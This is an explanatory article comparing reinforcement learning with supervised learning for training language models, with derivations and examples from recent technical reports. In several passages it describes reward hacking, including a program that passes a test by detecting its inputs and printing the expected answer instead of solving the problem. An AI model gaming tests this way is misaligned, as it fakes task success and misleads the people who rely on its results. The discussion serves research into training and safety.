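# Is reinforcement learning necessary to train human-level or superhuman AI?

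## The two kinds of training and three meanings of "necessary"

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Developers train frontier models, the most capable general systems of their time, in two ways. In supervised learning, the model receives an example and the right output, and training raises the probability of that output. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces its own output, a program or a person scores it, and training raises the probability of outputs that score well.

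RL became a much larger part of training in 2025. In a year-end review quoted by Simon Willison (2025), Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, wrote that RL with automatically checkable rewards had become the "de facto new major stage" of training. He added that this stage used up computing power that developers had originally intended for training models to predict text.

Whether AI needs RL to match or surpass skilled people is a question about capability, but much of the interest in it comes from safety. RL rewards high scores, so it also rewards exploiting any flaws in the scoring. Some safety researchers would therefore like to reach the same abilities by supervised learning alone.

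### One coding problem through three stages

The task in one small programming exercise is to write a program that takes the start and end times of a day's meetings and returns the smallest number of rooms that can hold them all. One test has three meetings, from 9 to 10, from 9 to 11 and from 10 to 12. The correct answer is 2, because the third meeting can use the room that the first leaves at 10. A program that wrongly counts the first and third meetings as overlapping returns 3.

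The model first meets the exercise, if at all, in pretraining, as ordinary text. Someone posted it on a forum or solved it in a public code repository, and the developer collected the page. At every position in the page the model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens, and training raises the probability of the token that in fact follows. Over a text of $T$ tokens, training reduces the loss

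$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}),$$

where $\pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t})$ is the probability that the model, with parameters $\theta$, gives to token $y_t$ after all the tokens before it. In form this is supervised learning: each position has an input, the text so far, and a right answer, the next token. But nobody sat down to write labels. The author of the page supplied them by writing the page, and for that reason researchers often call the method self-supervised. The labels record what people wrote, good or bad, so a forum answer that contains the careless program trains the model toward the careless program.

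Microsoft AI, for example, first trained its reasoning model MAI-Thinking-1 on 30 trillion tokens of web pages, code, books and papers by human authors, after trying to remove AI-generated text (*MAI-Thinking-1* technical report, 2026). It then trained the model on another 3.55 trillion tokens in "mid-training", with more emphasis on science, mathematics and code. Coding models now commonly have such a stage; *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) lists Qwen3-Coder-Next, GLM-5, Kimi-Dev and Composer 2 among them.

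Pretraining produces the base model, which developers judge by its pretraining loss, the same average taken over text held out of training. This loss is also called log-perplexity. Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist at OpenAI, published the company's own figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026). On OpenAI's internal codebase, the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and it has since dropped below 0.8. If these figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability assigned to the correct next token rose from about 37% to about 45%.

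In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the exercise becomes a prompt, and a programmer or another model supplies a full target answer, such as a short explanation and a correct program. The loss formula is the same, but it usually covers only the answer's tokens. The model still learns token by token, now from text that someone chose as an example of what it should produce. This stage does not run any programs written by the model being trained.

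RL does this without giving the model the target answer. The model writes a program, and a sandbox (an isolated computing environment) runs it on the tests, as *CodeScaler* (2026) describes for code models. Under the binary rule that *FrontierSmith* (2026) takes from competitive programming, a program scores 1 if it passes every test and 0 otherwise. The careless program and a page of gibberish both score 0, so the score doesn't indicate that the careless program's only fault is how it compares two times.

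To get a direction for learning out of such scores, Microsoft AI samples a group of 128 attempts at each problem and compares each attempt's score $R_i$ with the group's:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_{1:128})}{\text{std}(R_{1:128})}.$$

Suppose 32 of the 128 programs pass. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each passing program gets an advantage $A_i$ of about +1.73 and each failing one about −0.58. Training then pushes up the probability of the tokens in the passing programs and pushes down the rest, by a version of the policy gradient, whose mathematics the next section gives. All the tokens of an attempt share one number, including the sound lines of a failed program. If all 128 attempts fail, no attempt stands out and the problem teaches nothing. Microsoft AI therefore tries each problem 16 times first, and goes on to the full group only if between 5% and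 80% of those attempts succeed. (Its actual score also has smaller terms for length and for keeping the reasoning in English.)

According to the same report, the team gathered 160,000 competitive-programming problems for this stage, each with reference solutions that pass its tests. It could have fine-tuned the model on these solutions, but instead used them to check the problems and had the model learn from the scores.

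Developers run the stages in different orders. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, describes the standard paradigm as SFT, then RL, then on-policy distillation. Distillation means training one model (the student) to reproduce the outputs or output probabilities of another (the teacher). In the on-policy version, the student writes the text and is trained to match the teacher's probabilities at each token. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes training each specialist model with fine-tuning and then RL, followed by on-policy distillation in place of a final round of RL on mixed tasks.

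SFT before RL is optional. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek applied RL directly to a base model to produce R1-Zero, and its score on the 2024 problems of AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese, so DeepSeek started R1 with SFT on a few thousand readable worked examples, ran RL, fine-tuned on a selection of the resulting outputs together with other data, and ran RL again. Microsoft AI also started RL on a model that had seen no reasoning examples. It trained three specialist models this way (one for science and competition problems, one for software work and tool use, and one for helpfulness and safety), then fine-tuned a single model on their outputs and finished with a short round of RL.

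### Policies, verifiers and where the data come from

In RL terms, a model is a policy, a rule that gives each possible output a probability in each situation. *Large Language Model Post-Training*, a survey by Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), applies these terms to text. The situation, or state, is the prompt plus whatever the model has written so far, the action is the next token, and the trajectory is the whole output. A model that has never undergone RL is also a policy in this sense. Pretraining, SFT and RL all adjust the policy, so it makes sense to ask whether two of them could produce the same one.

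The reward is the score an attempt receives. A verifier is the program or model that checks whether an output is correct, here the test suite. Many tasks have no such check, so developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answers people would prefer, and use its prediction as the reward. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), on a model from the American developer Arcee, describes the common policy of using verifiable rewards where a task has an objective check and a learned reward model where it has none. DeepSeek did not use learned reward models for R1's reasoning tasks because it had found them prone to reward hacking, which means giving high scores to behaviour the designers did not intend. Test suites can also be hacked, for example by a program that passes the test by recognising its three meetings and printing 2, without solving the problem.

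Training data are on-policy when they come from the current model, and off-policy when they come from people, other models or earlier versions. For example, SFT on a programmer's solution is off-policy, while RL on the model's fresh attempts is on-policy. The distinction is less clear in large systems, because thousands of machines generate attempts while others update the model. Microsoft AI accepts attempts from versions up to 40 training steps old and discards older ones.

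The difference matters because, as Zhao and colleagues put it, the origin of the data determines which states the model trains on. Suppose the model has learned the meeting-room exercise only from correct solutions, so it has only practised writing lines that follow correct ones. If it makes a mistake in line three of its own program, it must then write line four in a kind of program it never saw in training. This difference between the situations a model trained on and those it meets when it acts is called distribution shift, and over a long task such mistakes can compound. On-policy data include the model's own mistakes. They also change as the model changes, so during an RL run the model can end up training on situations that nobody chose in advance.

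### Three questions in one word

"Is RL necessary?" can mean at least three things, and a person can consistently answer yes to one and no to another.

The first is a question of principle: is there some dataset on which supervised learning would yield the policy that RL reaches? On paper there is an easy candidate, namely the RL-trained model's own outputs. Call its policy $\pi^*$ and the student's $\pi$. For a given prompt, the student's average loss on a whole output $y$ drawn from $\pi^*$ is

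$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^*}\left[-\log \pi(y)\right] = H(\pi^*) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi).$$

The first term, the entropy of $\pi^*$, does not depend on the student. The second is the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero only when the two are identical. With unlimited samples, a large enough student and training that finds the minimum, supervised learning therefore produces a student that matches $\pi^*$.

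This also works fairly well in practice, where samples are limited. Microsoft AI found that SFT on about a million reasoning traces (written-out chains of reasoning) from its RL models was enough to match the teacher's performance. But a student can match the teacher's performance without having the same policy. When the team resumed RL, students that had learned only from the teacher's final version did worse than those that had learned from a range of strong versions.

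All of those traces came from RL, so the second question is whether anyone could make such a dataset if no system had ever undergone RL. DeepSeek's smaller models show how easy it is to confuse the two questions. The company fine-tuned them on about 800,000 samples that it had curated with R1. According to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), DeepSeek reported that they outperformed the small models it had tried to train directly with RL. Supervised learning worked better for the small models, but the data came from a larger model that had learned to reason through RL.

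To pass the second test, a dataset has to come from people, from models with no RL in their history, or from something like a search program. Such data is easy to find for the meeting-room exercise, which programmers solved long ago. It is harder to find for the long reasoning that R1 writes before an answer, because people seldom write down every false start. For a superhuman ability, there is by definition no human performance to copy. A clean experiment is also getting harder to run, because the web now holds a great deal of text from RL-trained chatbots, and a base model that learns from this text depends indirectly on RL even if its developer never uses it. Microsoft AI tried to strip such text from its corpus, which makes its base model a better test case than most.

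The third question is whether someone could make the dataset with a reasonable amount of compute and labor. One way to collect correct programs is to sample from a base model and keep those that pass the tests. If the model succeeds once in a thousand attempts, each correct program takes a thousand runs on average. If it succeeds once in a billion, the dataset is still possible in principle, but nobody will build it. Human experts can write some of the programs the model rarely gets right, but that takes their time.

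RL tasks also take work to build, and a fair comparison with supervised learning should include that work. Microsoft AI started with 102 million pull requests (proposed changes to public code) and ended with 265,617 software tasks whose tests reliably distinguished a correct fix from no fix, or roughly one task per 400 pull requests. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* credits essentially all of its post-training gains to better synthetic data and environments, with the training algorithms unchanged. A supervised method that selects its examples by running tests requires much of the same work.

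Answering no to the first question would settle the other two, but answering yes would leave both open. Much of the disagreement about RL is between people answering the first question and people thinking of the second or third.

There are three broad answers in the literature. The first is that RL can be rewritten as supervised learning, either on attempts that a verifier has selected or on attempts labeled with their results. The second is that RL is indispensable, because for some abilities nobody can supply examples until a system has found them by trial and error. The third is that RL mainly brings out what a model has already learned in pretraining. Pachocki at OpenAI comes close to this view when he lists RL with prompting and fine-tuning as ways to "elicit the latent capabilities" of a pretrained model.

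## Reinforcement learning rewritten as supervised learning on selected samples

A developer can use a verifier to improve a model without any step that looks like RL. The model writes many answers to each problem, the verifier checks them, and the developer fine-tunes the model on the answers that pass. This is called rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT), and its training step is ordinary SFT. The strongest version of the claim that RL is unnecessary is that RL does the same thing in smaller, more frequent steps.

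Eysenbach, Kumar and Gupta (2020), in *Reinforcement learning is supervised learning on optimized data*, described RL as a search for a good policy and good data at the same time. Supervised learning turns good data into a good policy, the policy helps to produce better data, and many RL algorithms alternate between the two. *Supervised learning and reinforcement learning are the same objective* (2026), an essay, makes the bolder claim that the only structural differences are the distribution that supplies the training samples and the direction of a KL divergence.

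The mathematics behind these claims is sound, but each result holds only under certain conditions, which matter a good deal when building a real system.

### The policy gradient as a weighted SFT gradient

Take a single prompt $x$, and let $R(y)$ be the reward for output $y$. RL maximises the expected reward,

$$J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, R(y).$$

The reward $R(y)$ for a given program $y$ is a fixed number, and only the probability of writing that program, $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, depends on the parameters $\theta$. The gradient of $J$, the direction in parameter space in which $J$ rises fastest, is therefore $\sum_y R(y)\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$. This formula doesn't require differentiating the sandbox that runs the tests, which would be impossible.

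There are far too many possible programs to add up this sum directly. The rule for differentiating a logarithm gives $\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta = \pi_\theta \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$, and substituting it turns the sum into an average over the model's own outputs:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[R(y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right].$$

This is the policy gradient, and a developer can estimate it by sampling. Ronald Williams published the method in 1992 as REINFORCE. SFT on a target output $y$ follows $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, so the policy gradient is the SFT gradient on outputs the model wrote itself, with each output weighted by its reward. The log-probability of an output is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so all its tokens share one weight.

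With a pass/fail reward the link is closer still. The expected reward is now just the success rate $p$. Failed outputs have a reward of zero and drop out, leaving

$$\nabla_\theta\, p = p \cdot \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,\middle|\, y \text{ correct}\right].$$

The expectation on the right is the average SFT gradient on the model's own correct samples. So on a single prompt, the two gradients point in the same direction, and the policy gradient is $p$ times as long as the SFT gradient. In the meeting-room exercise, 32 of 128 programs passed, so the policy-gradient step is a quarter as long as the SFT step, and a learning rate four times as large would make the two steps equal.

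This holds for one step on fresh samples. After the update, the old model's correct programs are no longer a random sample of the new model's correct programs, so the two gradients begin to differ.

### How much hard prompts count

With many prompts, no single learning rate can absorb the factor $p$, because $p$ differs between prompts. Dividing the last equation by $p$ shows that the average SFT gradient on correct samples is the gradient of $\log p$. Training on the same number of correct samples from every prompt therefore maximises the average of $\log p$, while plain policy gradient maximises the average of $p$. Suppose the model solves one exercise half the time and another once in a hundred attempts. The logarithm multiplies the first exercise's gradient by 2 and the second's by 100, so the harder exercise's weight relative to the easier one is 50 times what it is under plain policy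 gradient.

*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the relation exact with the series

$$\log p = -\sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \frac{(1-p)^k}{k}.$$

Here $(1-p)^k$ is the chance that $k$ attempts all fail, or one minus pass@k for that prompt. Ordinary RL keeps only the first term of the series. With $N$ attempts and $K$ successes on a prompt, summing the gradients of the successful attempts' log-probabilities and dividing by $N$ estimates the plain policy gradient. Dividing by $K$ instead estimates the gradient of the first $N$ terms, so more attempts bring the objective itself closer to $\log p$.

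RFT can weight prompts in either way, depending on how a developer prepares the data. In *Is It RL or Data?*, Chaudhry (2026) sampled 192 answers to each of 100 counting problems from a small base model and kept every distinct correct one. Hard problems made up 34 of the 100 but supplied 595 of the 7,961 kept samples, about 7%. Pooling the samples like this weights each prompt roughly by its success rate, as the plain policy gradient does. Keeping the same number of correct answers for each prompt would have given the logarithmic weighting.

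Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the RL method that DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), falls in between on hard prompts. The older method PPO subtracts a baseline from each reward and trains a second network, typically about as large as the model, to predict that baseline. GRPO drops this network and uses the mean reward of a group of answers (64 in DeepSeek's run) as the baseline, as in Microsoft AI's advantage formula.

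*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Mroueh, 2025) derives the resulting weights for a pass/fail reward. At a success rate of $p$, each success gets $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ and each failure gets $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$. At 25%, the weights are +1.73 and −0.58, as in the meeting-room example. At 90%, they are +0.33 and −3, so on an easy problem a rare failure moves the model more than any one success. The table shows the factor by which each method multiplies $\nabla p$ for a prompt.

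| Success rate on the prompt | Plain policy gradient (maximises $p$) | GRPO (maximises about $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$) | Equal correct samples per prompt (maximises $\log p$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| 20% | 1 | 2.5 | 5 |
| 50% | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 90% | 1 | 3.3 | 1.1 |

In *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, Davis and Recht (2025) showed that each of the three methods optimizes an increasing function of the success rate $p$, given in the table's headings. They saw no reason to prefer any of these functions to $p$ itself. Whichever function is used, a model flexible enough to reach the maximum would put all its probability on correct answers.

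Real models stop short of that point, so the weighting can matter. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* reports that its near-logarithmic weighting beat GRPO in every setting tested, and that on mathematics it needed up to 20 times fewer samples at test time. Both methods draw fresh samples from the current model, so comparing them gives evidence about how to weight prompts but little about whether RL is necessary.

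### Learning from failures

GRPO also lowers the probability of failed attempts, which RFT discards. In expectation, lowering their probability adds nothing new, so it isn't the real difference between RL and supervised learning, even though only RL seems to learn from mistakes.

The probabilities of all outputs sum to one, so the average of $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ over the model's own outputs is zero. Subtracting a constant baseline from every reward, which is done to reduce noise in the policy gradient, therefore leaves the expected gradient unchanged. Let $m_S$ be the average of $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ over successes, $m_F$ the average over failures, and $p$ the success rate. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) writes the near-logarithmic update as a multiple of $m_S - m_F$, a pull toward successes and a push away from failures. But since $p\,m_S + (1-p)\,m_F = 0$ in expectation,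 $m_F$ points opposite to $m_S$, so making correct programs more likely and making incorrect ones less likely move the parameters in the same direction.

With 128 samples instead of infinitely many, the 96 failed programs carry extra information because they show which mistakes the model makes now. But a method can be RL without using them. For example, *Don't Let Gains FADE* analyses a pass@k method that gives failures zero weight and learns from a group only when exactly one attempt succeeds.

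Failed answers matter more when a developer reuses old samples. Training can lower the log-probability of a failed answer without limit, and *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) warns that negative examples can then cause the model to fail catastrophically. Dropping them gives the objective an upper bound, but it also keeps the model closer to the distribution that produced the data, which limits how far training can go before new samples are needed. GRPO handles reuse by clipping, which stops a token from contributing to the update once its probability has moved by more than a set ratio in the rewarded direction. DeepSeek made only one update per batch in its run, so clipping had little effect.

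*DeepSeekMath* writes SFT, RFT, PPO and GRPO as one formula, a coefficient times the gradient of the log-probability. The methods differ in where the outputs come from and how the coefficient is set.

### Repeating the selection

A developer can run RFT once or in rounds, with the latest model writing the answers for each new round. STaR, which Eric Zelikman and colleagues published in 2022, uses rounds, as do the later methods ReST and ReST-EM. Expert iteration is a similar method in which a search procedure finds better outputs than the model would write unaided. Iterated RFT differs from RL in degree. In Chaudhry's experiment, iterated RFT sampled from three successive policies, while GRPO refreshed its policy 300 times.

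Eysenbach and colleagues gave a general reason why such rounds should work. For any distribution $q$ over outputs, and any reward that is never negative,

$$\log J(\theta) \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\left[\log R(y)\right] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, \pi_\theta).$$

The distribution $q$ represents the dataset. When $q$ is fixed, only the average log-probability of the data depends on the policy, so improving the policy is exactly SFT. The best $q$ for a fixed policy is proportional to $\pi_\theta(y)R(y)$. For a pass/fail reward, this is the model's own correct outputs in the proportions it produces them. This $q$ makes the two sides of the inequality equal, so each exact round of sampling, filtering and fine-tuning never lowers expected reward. Statisticians call this procedure expectation maximization.

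Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, extended the argument to data that nobody refreshes. Suppose a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which could be a group of people or another model, produced the outputs and a curator kept the good ones. The expected reward of the model in training equals $\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[R \cdot \pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}}]$, as long as $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ gives some probability to every rewarded output the model might write. Since $z \geq 1 + \log z$ for every positive $z$,

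$$J(\theta) \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[R(y)\log \pi_\theta(y)\right] + \text{constant}.$$

The first term on the right is the SFT objective on the curated data, so fine-tuning on good examples raises a lower bound on the RL objective.

As *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) notes, the floor becomes looser as the model diverges from the reference policy. If the reference policy is right 20% of the time and training raises the probability of all its correct outputs by the same factor, the floor and the true success rate both start at 20%. When the true rate reaches 40%, the floor is at 34%, and when the true rate reaches 100%, the floor is only at 52%. Qin and Springenberg tighten the floor by multiplying each example's weight by $\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}}$, so that examples the current model favours count for more. They report 66.7% on the 2024 AIME problems with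 this method and call its results competitive with more advanced RL algorithms.

### The optimum with a KL penalty

Everything so far concerns the direction of training. A separate result gives the destination. Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the starting model $\pi_0$, and so maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[r(y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0),$$

where $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Writing out the KL divergence and collecting the terms gives

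$$-\beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}.$$

The denominator becomes a probability distribution once we divide it by its sum, $Z$. Call the result $\pi^*$:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

The objective is then $-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) + \beta \log Z$. The last term does not depend on $\pi$, so the best policy is $\pi^*$, which makes the KL divergence zero. Its probabilities are proportional to the base model's probabilities times the exponential of the scaled reward.

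Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) pointed out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that this has the form of Bayes' rule. The base model is the prior, the factor $e^{r/\beta}$ is the evidence, and $\pi^*$ is the posterior, which is what the base model would predict after learning that its output is good. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) repeats the proof and notes that it is mathematically the same as the proof that justifies variational inference, a standard way of approximating posteriors.

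The formula also amounts to a recipe for a supervised dataset. Suppose a base model solves a problem 20% of the time, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and set $\beta = 0.5$. The evidence factor is $e^{2} \approx 7.39$ for correct answers and 1 for wrong ones, so the success rate at the optimum is

$$\frac{0.2 \times 7.39}{0.2 \times 7.39 + 0.8} \approx 65\%.$$

We can build a matching dataset by sampling 1,000 answers from the base model, of which about 200 are correct. We keep all the correct answers and keep each wrong one with probability $e^{-2}$, or about 13.5%, which leaves about 108 wrong answers. The remaining 308 answers, about 65% of them correct, are a sample from the RL optimum, obtained without RL. Discarding all the wrong answers instead conditions exactly on success, so 100% of the remaining answers are correct. The penalised optimum approaches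 this as $\beta$ shrinks, and at $\beta = 0.1$ more than 99.9% of its answers are already correct.

GRPO with a KL penalty has a different optimum because it divides the reward by its standard deviation, which enlarges it. In the same example the standard deviation is 0.4, so dividing by it multiplies the reward by 2.5. Mroueh's formula then gives a success rate of about 97% after one idealised round, and further rounds bring it closer to 100%. The formula assumes a base success rate above zero.

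Norouzi, Bengio and colleagues (2016) had already applied this idea to speech recognition and machine translation in *Reward Augmented Maximum Likelihood for Neural Structured Prediction*. Their target distribution is proportional to $e^{r(y)/\tau}$, with no base model, and the reward measures how few edits separate an output from a human reference answer. They could sample from the target directly by picking a number of edits and making that many to the reference. Training on these altered sentences with ordinary maximum likelihood improved results on both tasks compared with training on the references alone.

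They also proved that RL with an entropy bonus (a reward for keeping outputs varied) has the same optimum as their supervised method. RL minimises $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, q)$ using samples from the model, which changes during training, while their method minimises $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$ using samples from a fixed target $q$. But their method needs a reference to edit. A test suite for the meeting-room exercise can check whether a program is good, but it doesn't supply a reference program.

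Korbak and colleagues concluded from the Bayesian reading that RL is the wrong framework for fine-tuning language models. Without the penalty, they argued, RL drives a model toward a small set of top-scoring outputs, whereas methods that approach a target distribution without RL work well. They were writing about training on human preferences, where variety matters, but one correct program is often enough for a coding problem with a reliable test suite.

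Some current training, including Chaudhry's GRPO runs, also sets the KL penalty to zero. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) observes that explicit KL penalties often make little difference compared with stopping training early. Without a penalty, every policy that always answers correctly is optimal, including one that recites a single memorised program for each problem. The formula for $\pi^*$ then no longer specifies a unique policy, and the one the model reaches depends on the course of training.

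### From the existence of a dataset to a trained model

In principle, supervised learning can replace RL with a KL penalty, because anyone with the base model, a verifier and unlimited samples could produce the target dataset by filtering. In practice, the first difficulty is getting enough samples.

If the base model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, conditioning on success still gives 100% accuracy in theory. But the chance that 192 samples include at least one success is $1 - 0.999^{192}$, or about 17%, and raising it to 95% takes roughly 3,000 samples. In Chaudhry's mixed set, five of the 100 problems had no correct answer among their 192 samples, so they gave RFT no correct samples to train on.

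RL with the same verifier has the same problem, since GRPO gets no gradient from a group of attempts that all fail. Davis and Recht conclude that if neither the base model nor the engineer can produce correct answers, no version of the policy gradient can solve this problem. If a person can write a correct solution, SFT can train on it even when the model would almost never produce it, which Zhao and colleagues list among the strengths of off-policy data. Supervised learning can therefore have the advantage when successes are rare and someone knows the answer.

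RL can raise the model's success rate during training. Practice on easier problems may raise the success rate on the hard one from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 50. The next 192 attempts then have about a 98% chance of including a success, so the model can learn from the problem directly. A dataset drawn once from the base model misses this improvement. The formula for $\pi^*$ defines the intended result of training in terms of the base model's probabilities, but it doesn't provide a way to find outputs that the base model hardly ever produces. Iterated RFT also benefits from fresh samples, so any method that collects new data from the improved model has this advantage, whatever its loss function.

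Even with plenty of correct samples, the proofs cover only the prompts in the training set, and most assume that the model can represent any distribution. Developers care about new prompts, and a real model may be unable to represent the target distribution. SFT and RL can then produce different models, even though both have the target as their optimum. Suppose the correct programs for an exercise come in two kinds, and a small model cannot write both without sometimes mixing them into a hybrid that fails. SFT on samples from the target heavily penalizes giving either kind a very low probability, so the model learns to write both and produces some hybrids. RL with a KL penalty heavily penalizes writing programs that the target almost never contains, so the model can do better by writing only one kind.

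The algebra can't determine how large such differences are. Chaudhry's GRPO runs scored 10.9 percentage points higher on test problems than RFT with the same prompts and verifier, but the comparison used only one small model and one artificial task.

The equivalence also means that relabelling RL as supervised learning does not avoid RL. Qin and Springenberg's title describes fine-tuning on curated data as RL, which is accurate when the data is filtered by a score. The filter keeps the program that passes the meeting-room test by printing 2 instead of solving the problem, and the next round of supervised learning makes similar programs more likely.

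## Supervised learning conditioned on the wanted result

Return conditioning keeps the failed attempts that rejection sampling discards. The developer labels every attempt with its result and trains the model by supervised learning to reproduce the attempt given the label. After training, the developer asks the model for a high result. In the meeting-room exercise, all 128 programs would go into the training set, 32 labeled "passes" and 96 labeled "fails", and the developer would later write "passes" in front of a new exercise.

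The careless program is still a good example of how to fail the exercise. *Reward-Conditioned Policies* (Kumar, Peng and Levine, 2019) bases its method on this idea, treating an attempt with a mediocre result as ideal training data for a policy that aims at a mediocre result. If this works, a developer can train a policy from scores without computing a policy gradient. *Training Agents using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues, 2019) quotes what Andrew Barto and Thomas Dietterich wrote in 2004 about turning RL into supervised learning: "In general, there is no way to do this." Their reason was that a score measures how good an action was, while supervised learning requires knowing which action would have been best.

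### Three versions of the algorithm

Many RL methods learn to predict the return, the sum of the rewards over an attempt, from a situation and an action. *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down* (Schmidhuber, 2019) instead makes the return an input and the action the output. Its system receives commands of the form "get so much reward within so much time". Each pair of moments in the record of the system's past behavior provides a training example. The network learns to output the action the system took at the first moment, given the reward it collected between the two moments and the time between them. A record of 1,000 steps therefore yields about half a million examples. Meanwhile, a copy of the network keeps acting under ambitious commands, such as to get twice the largest reward so far, and its new experience joins the training data.

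Srivastava and colleagues illustrate what the network learns with a toy world. One action earns 2 points but leads to a step that loses 1 point, and another earns 1 point and ends the attempt. The network takes the first action when asked for 2 points in one step or 1 point in two steps, and the second when asked for 1 point in one step. Their practical version starts with random attempts, then repeatedly trains the network, asks it for somewhat more than its best attempts achieved, and stores the new attempts. It keeps only the best attempts in memory, so it also filters its training data.

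Kumar and colleagues derived a similar loop from RL with a limit on the KL divergence from the policy that collected the data. As with the KL-penalised optimum in the previous section, the best distribution over attempts $\tau$ and returns $Z$ is the old one times an exponential, $p^*(\tau, Z) \propto p_{\text{old}}(\tau, Z)\,e^{Z/\beta}$. It splits into two parts:

$$p^*(\tau \mid Z) = p_{\text{old}}(\tau \mid Z), \qquad p^*(Z) \propto p_{\text{old}}(Z)\,e^{Z/\beta}.$$

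For a given return, the best distribution over attempts is the one already in the data, which plain supervised learning can fit without weighting the examples. All the improvement comes from choosing which return to ask for. In experiments on simulated control tasks, labelling each action with its advantage (how much better the attempt went than a learned prediction for that situation) worked better than labelling it with the raw return. The advantage version matched or beat PPO but did worse than the best RL algorithms of the time.

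Both of these methods collect new attempts as they go. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, worked with a fixed dataset and the architecture behind language models. They wrote each attempt as one long sequence,

$$\hat R_1, s_1, a_1, \hat R_2, s_2, a_2, \ldots$$

where $s_t$ is the situation, $a_t$ the action and $\hat R_t$ the reward still to come. The model learns to predict each action from the most recent part of the sequence. To use it, the developer writes in a target, such as an expert's score, and the starting situation. The model acts, the developer subtracts any reward it earns from the target, and the cycle repeats until the attempt ends.

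Chen and colleagues tested the Decision Transformer on a small game in which the player has to pick up a key in the first room, cross an empty second room and reach a door in the third, and gets no reward until then. Random play succeeds 3.1% of the time. After training on 10,000 random attempts, the Decision Transformer succeeded 94.6% of the time, compared with 13.3% for CQL, a strong RL method for fixed datasets that learns to predict future reward. In a simulated hopping task, they held back all reward until the end of each attempt. CQL's score fell from 111 to 9, while the Decision Transformer's stayed at about 107. Language models normally face late rewards too, because the programs or proofs they write are usually scored only when complete.

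But in the key game, copying only the successful attempts worked just as well, at 95.1%. Over eight robot-control datasets, the Decision Transformer averaged 56.1 and copying the best tenth of the data averaged 56.7. Labeling attempts with their results did help when data were scarce. On the Atari game Breakout, with 1% of a large record of play, the Decision Transformer scored 267.5 on a scale where a professional player scores 100. Copying the best tenth scored 28.5, and copying everything scored 138.9. With so few good attempts available, training on the bad ones too was useful, as long as the labels distinguished them.

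### When a good result was luck

Suppose a model can choose between a safe action that always gives a reward of 6 and a gamble that gives 10 one time in ten and otherwise 0, for an average of 1. In a dataset of 1,000 attempts labeled with their rewards, half of them gambles, 500 attempts are labeled 6, about 50 are labeled 10 and about 450 are labeled 0. Every attempt labeled 10 was a gamble, so a model trained on this data gambles every time it is asked for 10, and its reward averages 1. A larger dataset would only make the model more certain to gamble.

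Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, give the formula behind this. With unlimited data, a model that receives a request for return $g$ in situation $s$ chooses action $a$ with probability

$$\pi(a \mid s, g) = \beta(a \mid s)\,\frac{P(g \mid s, a)}{P(g \mid s)},$$

where $\beta$ is now the policy that produced the data. The fraction depends on how often the action led to exactly $g$. What the action led to the rest of the time doesn't enter. The policy gradient does count the other outcomes. It gives each winning gamble a weight of 10, but only one gamble in ten wins, so gambling gets an average weight of 1 against 6 for the safe action, and training moves toward safety. The derivation by Kumar and colleagues misses this because its optimum $p^*$ reweights whole attempts, including the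 dice rolls inside them, as if the model could choose how the dice fall. Advantage labels do not remove the problem either. In this dataset the average return is 3.5, so a winning gamble gets +6.5 and the safe action only +2.5.

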